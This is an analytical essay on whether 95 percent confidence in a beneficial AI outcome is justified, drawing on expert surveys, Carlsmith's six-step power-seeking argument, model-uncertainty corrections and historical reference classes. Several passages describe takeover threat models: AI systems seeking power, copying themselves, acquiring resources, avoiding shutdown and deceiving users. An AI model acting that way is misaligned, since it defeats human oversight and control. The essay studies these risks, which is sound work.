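In the 2023 survey, each researcher also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent for the probability that future AI advances would cause such an outcome, and 10 percent in a version limited to cases in which humans were unable to control advanced AI. A single person could not consistently give both answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Each researcher saw just one version, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made disaster easier to imagine.

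The third version covered the next 100 years, and its median answer was 5 percent, the same as for the version with no time limit. So the researchers either expected nearly all the danger to come within a century or paid little attention to the time limit.

Wording changed the forecasts of timing even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to be able to do every task by certain years, and asked others in which year the probability would reach certain levels. The first group forecast an even chance in 34 years, and the second in 17. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

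In the most extreme case, from a different study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as the chance of being killed by lightning, about 1 in 300,000. They answered in the form "1 in X". People who say 5 percent may therefore mean "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The reply is convincing for the AI researchers, but a much smaller effect would still matter here, because raising the chance of disaster from 5 to 10 percent is enough to rule out 95 percent confidence in benefit.

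Researchers can also misreport the answers to a carefully worded question. An early LEAP question asked panelists to predict what panelists would say, and the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. A panelist who was certain that 30 percent of the panel would describe AI progress as rapid would answer 30 percent, despite having no doubt about the prediction. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for correcting its report and credits the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error.

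### Who answers

Who is asked can affect the results more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event about AI risk answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. The question was also slightly different, and AI had advanced in the meantime.

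Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, so a similar effect could have raised their estimates, but several facts suggest that any increase was small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the other respondents. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted.

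Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different objection, that simply asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. It also discussed effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat and has close ties to Open Philanthropy, one of the survey's funders. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. But asking about extinction does encourage people to take it seriously, and an equally prominent question about curing all disease might have made them more hopeful. The five-category question is fairer in this respect because it includes both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

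### Why experts disagree

Answers to the general extinction question ran from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models. To investigate why estimates vary so widely, Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 111 replied.

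Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as more like an agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. When asked to rate their agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and other academics 2.9. People who disagree about this will interpret the same evidence differently. Someone who trusts the off switch will see a model that deceives its users as a faulty product, while someone who doesn't may see it as an early sign of losing control.

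Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Overall, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. This may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so reading may not have caused their worry. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme Field belonged to.

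Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They could agree with this and still think catastrophe is unlikely, because even a 5 percent chance of human extinction would worry most people.

Discussion should reduce disagreement about AI risk if the disagreement comes only from ignorance of the other side's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents investigate their dispute together. It brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

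Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two sides hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 percent to 20 percent. One of the best questions the researchers found was whether evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, answering it would close only about 1 percentage point of the remaining 20-point gap.

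The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median was a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within that period, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such harm. Even a typical sceptic, who gave a very low probability of AI catastrophe this century, was far from 95 percent confident that AI would turn out well in the long run.

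Individual experts are unsure as well. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Settling every disagreement between the experts would therefore still leave a lot of uncertainty.

### Whether expert agreement could justify 95 percent

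The typical answer in each of these groups falls short of 95 percent confidence in a beneficial outcome. The closest are people who think extinction very unlikely. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, for example, gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but that estimate doesn't show how likely AI is to be beneficial.

Even if nearly all experts did say 95 percent, the value of their agreement would depend on how they reached it. Five opinions that rest on the same argument provide little more evidence than one, and AI researchers read many of the same papers and study the same systems.

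AI researchers also lack practice at this kind of prediction. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but no AI researcher has seen how advanced AI turns out for a civilisation. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects. Averages can still be more accurate than individual guesses, but only if the errors go in different directions. If the whole field wrongly assumed, for example, that people will always notice a dangerous system in time, averaging would not correct the error.

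Surveys are much better evidence about what experts believe. They show that some people working in AI are worried about extinction. AI Impacts points out that people used to say nobody in the field was, which would have been reassuring if true. The surveys also show that informed people can look at the evidence and be far less than 95 percent confident. Someone who is 95 percent confident of a good outcome needs reasons to think that the 38 percent of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 1 in 10 chance have missed or misjudged something. Someone equally confident of a bad outcome has to think the same of even more researchers, the 68 percent who thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

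## Building the number from an argument, and allowing for a flawed argument

Surveys show what experts believe, but a person who is 95 percent confident of a beneficial outcome ought to be able to say why. One way is to split the outcome into conditions that must all hold, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply. For example, a picnic might need a dry day and enough guests. If the chance of a dry day is 70 percent, and the chance of enough guests on a dry day is 80 percent, the chance of the picnic is 56 percent. The 80 percent has to be the figure for dry days, because fewer people would come in the rain.

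### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability of a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

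| Condition, by 2070 | Credence if the conditions above hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
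| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two credences of 40 percent reduce the total most. Carlsmith expected safe systems to be hard to build because current methods reward good behaviour without giving developers direct control over a system's objectives. But he thought that training strongly against power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, fell far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. A trillion-dollar disaster could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

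In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had always described the number as unstable. His central estimate had moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the conditions, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in positive terms, in case the negative wording had influenced him, and got a probability of about 95 percent that humanity avoids this catastrophe. About half of that 95 percent comes from futures without much advanced AI. He gave a 35 percent chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems at a reasonable cost by 2070, and another 13 percent (a fifth of the remaining 65) that people could build them but would have no strong incentive to. Someone who claims that advanced AI will benefit civilisation can't count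 these futures as support. If we assume that APS systems are feasible and in demand, and keep Carlsmith's other four credences, the risk almost doubles to 9.9 percent and the chance of avoiding it falls to about 90 percent. The estimate still doesn't account for people who misuse AI, or for futures in which humanity keeps its power but is worse off.

### Four conditions for benefit

The same method can produce a probability of benefit. Suppose that advanced AI will be beneficial only if all of these conditions hold:

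1. People keep control of advanced AI systems.
2. Nobody uses the systems to cause a catastrophe or set up a lasting tyranny.
3. The gains reach most people.
4. The gains outweigh what people lose, such as work or privacy.

If the four conditions are independent and equally probable, each needs a probability of 98.7 percent for the total to reach 95 percent, because 0.987 to the fourth power is about 0.95. Each condition can therefore have only about a 1 in 78 chance of failing. If each has a probability of 95 percent, the total is 81 percent, and at 90 percent each it falls to 66 percent.

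The conditions probably aren't independent, though. A society that can keep control of its AI systems is probably also better at preventing misuse. Suppose each of the four conditions fails in three of 100 equally likely futures. If the failures are independent, all four conditions hold in about 89 futures. But if most of the failures occur in the same few badly run societies, the 12 failures might fall in only five futures, and the other 95 would be beneficial. A probability of 97 percent for each condition would then be enough to reach 95 percent overall.

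The election forecaster Nate Silver ignored such connections in 2015, titotal recounts, when he gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. But a candidate who has survived the early stages has shown strengths that also help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low.

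Correlation between the four conditions can raise the chance that all of them hold, but not above the probability of the least likely one. An overall probability of 95 percent therefore requires at least 95 percent for each condition. Anyone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of a 10 percent chance of disaster from loss of control can give the first condition at most 90 percent, and so cannot reach 95 percent overall.

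Some of the conditions may also work against each other. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants is less likely to escape human control, but it is also more useful to a dictator. If success on one condition makes failure on another more likely, the two failures occur together less often, so the optimist needs slightly more than 98.7 percent confidence in each condition.

### How the choice of steps affects the answer

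The more conditions an argument has, the lower the product of their probabilities tends to be, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* illustrates this with silly conditions, such as that the vacuum of space hasn't decayed and destroyed everything. If modesty stops a forecaster from giving any of them more than 99 percent, ten such conditions reduce the product to about 90 percent. An optimist whose case rests on ten independent conditions has the same difficulty, because each would need a probability of about 99.5 percent for the product to reach 95 percent.

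Carlsmith checked for this problem by redoing the calculation with three conditions instead of six, and still got about 5 percent. The check is weak, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six and knew what answer they gave. Using fewer conditions is also not necessarily better, because someone who estimates the probability of a beneficial outcome in a single step may forget how many things have to go right.

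Multiplication also leaves out any route to the outcome that skips a condition. For example, an AI system without all three APS properties might still seize power, or somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his product a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. His steps describe what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. The forecaster Eli Lifland objects to this framing in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, because he thinks it more natural to ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety requires several achievements, failing at any one of them leaves people in danger.

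The objection also applies to the four conditions for benefit. Civilisation might lose some control over AI and still be better off, or the gains might be so large that it would be better off even if they were badly shared. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to an outcome tends to make it look improbable, whether the outcome is good or bad. A forecaster can test for this by doing both calculations. Someone who gets 5 percent for catastrophe and 66 percent for benefit has to believe there is a 29 percent chance of neither. If that seems far too high, at least one of the calculations has left out some routes to its outcome.

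Small changes also compound. Raising the first five of Carlsmith's credences by ten percentage points each increases the estimated risk from 5 to 12 percent, and lowering them by ten points each reduces it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say whether their credence in one of these conditions is 40 or 50 percent, yet shifts of that size in opposite directions produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than six.

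### Uncertain inputs

In the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tries to account for uncertainty about the inputs. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, and to estimate the probability of each of six steps closely based on Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. When Bates asked for that probability directly, the average answer was 23.2 percent.

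Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, the simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, while around 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more. Low answers have so much influence because high ones can't offset them. For example, four steps at 60 percent, one at 10 percent and one at 100 percent multiply to 1.3 percent.

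Bates summarised the 5,000 results with a geometric mean, which gave the headline figure of 1.6 percent. In principle, this means converting each risk to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of average for possible worlds. Suppose one urn has 1 black ball in 100, another has 50 in 100, and a coin flip decides which urn a ball is drawn from. The chance of a black ball is 25.5 percent, the ordinary average of 1 and 50 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 percent. Anyone who relied on that figure and sold 9-cent tickets paying a dollar on a black ball would lose about 16 cents per ticket on average.

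The simulation's results show that 1.6 percent is too low to be the overall chance of catastrophe. If 5 percent of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50 percent, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance. One critic put the ordinary average of all the simulated risks at just under 10 percent.

Geometric means have better support as a way to combine several people's opinions about the same event, and the survey answers began as opinions. Bates also regards the spread of the results as more important than any average, because a world with a 1 percent risk and a world with a 50 percent risk call for different precautions. This is a good reason to investigate which world we live in, but someone who must state a single credence first should use the ordinary average.

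Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no signs of aliens. The average number of civilisations is misleading for that question. If a coin flip decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone. Averaging does not cause the same problem in Bates's model because the quantities are already probabilities.

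The simulation also combines answers from different people as if the steps were unrelated. Someone who expects safe AI to be easy to build may also expect people to stop a misbehaving system, but the simulation can pair that person's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the other. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. It would also be awkward for an optimist to rely on, because if we applied it to the four conditions for benefit, a few low answers would pull down the probability of benefit in the same way.

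### The chance that the argument is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the argument's structure is correct. An argument might give a 99 percent probability of benefit, but that figure applies only if the argument is sound. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind a probability is wrong, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include it.

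Let X be the outcome and A the argument. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of X is the probability that X happens and A is sound, plus the probability that X happens and A is flawed. Each of these is a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition:

**P(X) = P(X given A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X given A flawed) × P(A flawed)**

The last part of the formula matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Suppose an optimist has an argument that, if sound, makes benefit 99 percent likely. The optimist thinks the argument is 85 percent likely to be sound, and would put the chance of benefit at 60 percent without it. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15, or about 93 percent. To reach 95 percent, the optimist would have to be about 90 percent sure that the argument is sound.

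The table shows how sure the optimist has to be in other cases.

| Probability of benefit if the argument is flawed | Argument gives 97% | Argument gives 99% | Argument gives 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| 60% | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 79% | 75% |

An argument that puts the probability of benefit at exactly 95 percent justifies 95 percent confidence only if the optimist is certain that the argument is sound or would be just as confident without it. Even an apparent proof that AI will be beneficial supports only 94 percent confidence if it has a 15 percent chance of being wrong and the optimist would otherwise put the probability of benefit at 60 percent.

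### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 percent of the time.

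These are mostly errors of calculation, and anyone can check the multiplication in an argument about AI. Mistakes in the model or the underlying theory are harder to find. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside, and the true age is more than a hundred times his upper figure.

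Arguments about advanced AI are more likely than most scientific papers to contain Kelvin's kind of error, because there is no established theory of how systems much more capable than people will behave, or of how societies will respond to them. The error rates from medicine and biology are therefore probably too low for these arguments, and 90 percent confidence that any given one is sound is hard to justify.

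Ord and colleagues' main case is the safety of particle colliders. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more strangelets. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that the stars have survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause throughout space. But the analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

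The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held.

For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main worry was that it would make a black hole that consumed the Earth. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if there were only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could put it that low without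 further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question. The collider has since operated without disaster, but this is weak evidence about the size of the original risk, because even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the Earth would have survived 999 times out of 1,000.

The physicists' safety report gave several arguments, each meant to hold even if the others failed, and the optimist could try to do the same. Black holes should evaporate almost immediately, for example, but if they didn't, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds. Suppose the optimist had two independent arguments for benefit, each 85 percent likely to be sound and each giving 99 percent if it is. The chance that both are flawed would be only 2.25 percent, and the overall probability of benefit would be about 98 percent. But the arguments would have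 to rest on different assumptions. If both assume that methods for controlling today's models will work on much more capable ones, a single mistake could defeat both.

### The correction for pessimists

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones, so it affects confident pessimists too. Suppose a pessimist's argument gives a 99 percent probability of disaster and is 85 percent likely to be sound, and the probability of disaster is 10 percent if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of disaster is then about 86 percent. To be 95 percent confident of disaster, the pessimist would have to be about 96 percent sure that the argument is sound.

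Roman Yampolskiy's reported p(doom) of 99.99 percent requires near certainty that his argument is sound. Even if disaster were certain with a sound argument and 50 percent likely with a flawed one, the chance of a flaw could be no more than 1 in 5,000, which is far lower than the rate at which hospital staff make dosing errors.

Philosophers continue to question basic parts of the case for disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which many systems seek power to a degree that disempowers humanity, rather than just finding some power useful. He examines the leading defences and finds that none establishes a version this strong. If he is right, this argument loses much of its force, but its conclusion could still be true, and AI could also cause a disaster in other ways.

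Carlsmith had similar doubts about his own report. His scenario seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already worried about it. But the correction makes less difference to a moderate estimate like his. If his argument gives a risk of 5 percent, is 60 percent likely to be sound, and would leave a risk of 2 percent if flawed, the overall risk is 3.8 percent. If a flawed argument would instead leave a risk of 15 percent, the overall risk is 9 percent.

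### Does deep uncertainty favour safety?

The formula requires a probability for the case where the argument fails, and people disagree about what to believe in that case. One view is that fears of disaster deserve little weight when nobody can predict the future. The economist Tyler Cowen defended something close to this view in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), arguing that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire or the printing press and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including the one where AI destroys humanity. He also thought that speculation favours pessimists, because it is easier to imagine everything blowing up than how a complicated new society would hold together.

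In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to reason that because we have no idea how something will go, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. The first is that inventions have hardly ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should start from a very low probability. He answered that this depends on the reference class, since the record looks terrible if we compare AI with the more intelligent species that replaced earlier human ancestors.

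Even if disaster is only one of perhaps a hundred scenarios, its probability need not be about 1 percent, because the scenarios may not be equally likely. Counting scenarios also lets anyone make disaster look less probable by inventing more harmless ones. The starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but listing these options doesn't make an attack less likely.

The last argument is that we should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander objected that a lack of proof is not evidence of safety. He recalled doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had done the studies. Cowen did later put the burden of proof on people who worry about AI. His post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) includes a summary of an interview in which he argued that they need a more convincing case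 and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. This may be a sensible rule for deciding when governments should restrict a technology, but we can't use it to estimate how likely disaster is.

Cowen is right that a detailed story about the future is usually improbable. But disaster could come about in many ways, as could benefit, and the probabilities of those ways add up. If all specific scenarios are unlikely, the specific ways AI might benefit civilisation are unlikely too. Cowen still expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-term prediction he says nobody can make well. His practical argument is stronger. He argues that the relatively stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so giving up AI would not bring safety. One can accept this and still be far less than 95 percent confident that AI will turn out well.

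Alexander gave a 33 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and held that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50 percent. But we do know some things about AI, and ignorance should not push every estimate towards the middle. titotal describes an imaginary man who knows little about volcanoes and assumes that this makes an eruption reasonably likely. To be humble, he gives a 5 percent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, while the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

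So uncertainty alone implies neither a very low nor a middling probability of disaster. An optimist whose argument fails needs another reason to think that AI will be beneficial. Without one, they might fall back on a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. If their argument would justify 99 percent confidence when sound, they would then need to be about 92 percent sure that it is sound to reach 95 percent overall.

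## What the record of past technologies can support

Many optimists would base their case on history rather than on an argument about how AI works. People have feared new technologies for centuries, yet few of us would give up electricity or engines. If AI is a technology of this kind, earlier technologies may be a better guide to its effects than a chain of reasoning about the future.

### The historical case for optimism

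In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) credits the rise in living standards to people applying their intelligence to science, medicine, energy and much else, and expects AI to add to that intelligence. He puts the rise at about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, which is far too high by any usual measure of income per person, but he is right that living standards have risen. Even Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about inventions that could destroy civilisation, calls the effect of past inventions "overwhelmingly positive". The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have also risen in the last two centuries.

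Andreessen also argues that the fears were mostly wrong. Workers have worried about machines taking their jobs since the mechanical loom, and people worried again about outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. In standard economics, a machine that lets fewer workers make the same goods makes those goods cheaper, and customers spend what they save on other things, which other people have to make. Employers also compete for workers who have become more productive, which pushes wages up. As for inequality, a company that owns a new technology earns most by selling it to everybody, which is why cars and mobile phones did not stay luxuries.

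This mechanism depends on people still doing something better or more cheaply than machines. Andreessen considers a world where machines replace all existing human labour, and predicts collapsing prices and an enormous boom. But no earlier technology could do every job, so his prediction comes from theory rather than the record. Low prices would also be little help to people without wages or property.

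*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a more cautious version of the case. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but gave people time to adjust. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products built on it, and the slow adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides on the essay give the example of a language model (the invention), an AI code editor (the product), and individuals who start making simple apps with it (early adoption). In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they conclude that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

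Slow adoption protects people in a hospital, where a cautious majority sets the pace, but it protects them less from a criminal or an army that does not want to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor address such dangers in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

An optimist can't easily argue both that AI resembles past technologies and that it is unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts because they treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Andreessen calls AI a computer program like any other, but also thinks it is probably more important than electricity. In a later manifesto, excerpted in Axios' *Shield your eyes*, he foresees an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights". Axios points out that utopians and doomers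 both believe AI is unprecedented. The more unprecedented it is, the less we can learn about it from the history of electricity, so an optimist who relies on history should expect fairly ordinary benefits.

### Eighteen successes in a row

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen next time as:

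**(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)**

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the record began. With no record, the rule gives 1/2. If 18 comparable technologies were all beneficial, it gives 19/20, or 95 percent, for the next one. If one of the 18 was harmful, the probability drops to 18/20, or 90 percent.

Each failure adds 19 to the number of successes needed for 95 percent confidence. Laplace's rule of succession sets the odds of success at successes plus one to failures plus one, so odds of 19 to 1 require 18 successes with no failures, 37 with one, and 56 with two.

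The rule follows from three assumptions. The first is that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The second is that, if we knew this chance, the result of one trial would not help us predict another. The third is that, before seeing the record, we consider every value of the chance equally likely, so a 3 percent chance of benefit is as plausible as a 97 percent chance.

This starting point is a choice. A common alternative, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, gives more weight to chances near 0 or 1. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. Nine successes in a row are then enough for 95 percent, because 9.5 ÷ 10 is 0.95. The optimist could therefore reduce the number of successes needed from 18 to nine by changing an assumption that the historical record does not settle.

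### Are there eighteen cases?

Andreessen's essay mentions about ten technologies that he regards as successes or as targets of mistaken fears: fire, the mechanical loom, electricity, cars, radio, computers, microchips, the internet, mobile phones and search engines. Under Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes out of ten would give the next technology an 11/12, or 92 percent, chance of success. But seven of the ten are electricity or run on it, and a search engine is hardly a separate test from the internet. If we count those seven as one case, we have four cases, and the rule gives 5/6, or 83 percent.

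A list of general-purpose technologies leaves out many disappointments, and adding printing, the steam engine or railways would not change that. Economists use the term for technologies that have already spread through much of the economy and made other inventions possible, and people don't usually adopt something that widely unless they find it useful. Nobody can know yet whether AI belongs on the list.

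Collections of failed fears have a similar problem. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects past panics about technology. In his annotations to Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, why those people aren't in the archive. Such a collection can show that warnings are sometimes wrong, but finding out how often would require collecting the correct ones too.

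Using this record also requires judging which technologies were beneficial. The mechanical loom gave later generations cheap clothes but ruined many hand weavers of the time. Ocean-going ships look like a success to the descendants of those who sailed them, but Bostrom notes that the inventions that brought Europeans to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania could count as civilisation-destroying for the indigenous peoples there. Andreessen credits nuclear weapons with helping to end one world war and prevent another. Jacobs answers that the two bombs dropped on Japan killed 300,000 people, by his count, and that their successors could still kill far more.

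Some verdicts may also change. In 1900, engines that burn coal and oil would have seemed an obvious success. They may still be one, but the harm from the warming they cause is not yet known. Since changing one verdict among the 18 would lower the optimist's estimate from 95 to 90 percent, the calculation requires more agreement about history than exists.

### Which past cases AI resembles

All of this assumes that general-purpose technologies are the right reference class, or set of past cases, to compare AI with. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem, in which an event's probability depends on how the event is classified, affects credences (degrees of belief) as well as frequencies. A person's credence depends on which facts they consider, and someone who classes AI as a technology considers different facts from someone who classes it as a weapon.

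The table applies Laplace's rule to three classes. The verdicts on weapons are made up for illustration, since people would disagree about them.

| Class | Cases that turned out to be beneficial | Probability of benefit from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 10 of the 10 in Andreessen's essay | 92% |
| Major new weapons | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Arrival of a more capable species, judged by those already there | 0 of 2 (Neanderthals and Denisovans) | 25% |

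Each class has some support. Armies want AI, and AI makes some attacks easier, as Andreessen accepts. The Neanderthals and Denisovans died out after *Homo sapiens* reached their territory, and Bostrom thinks our species' better technology probably contributed. But Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, train it or sell access to it, so the comparison leaves out much of what might keep AI under control. The class could also include dogs, which have benefited from living with a more capable species, and cattle, which exist in enormous numbers but mostly end up in slaughterhouses.

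These cases don't justify 95 percent confidence in a bad outcome either. Laplace's rule would require 18 arrivals of a more capable species, all bad for the residents, and the table lists two.

One response is to average the classes, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose the record of general-purpose technologies justified complete certainty of benefit, and the other two classes, which average about 31 percent, were equally plausible alternatives. To be 95 percent confident of benefit, the optimist would then have to be 93 percent sure that general-purpose technologies are the right class.

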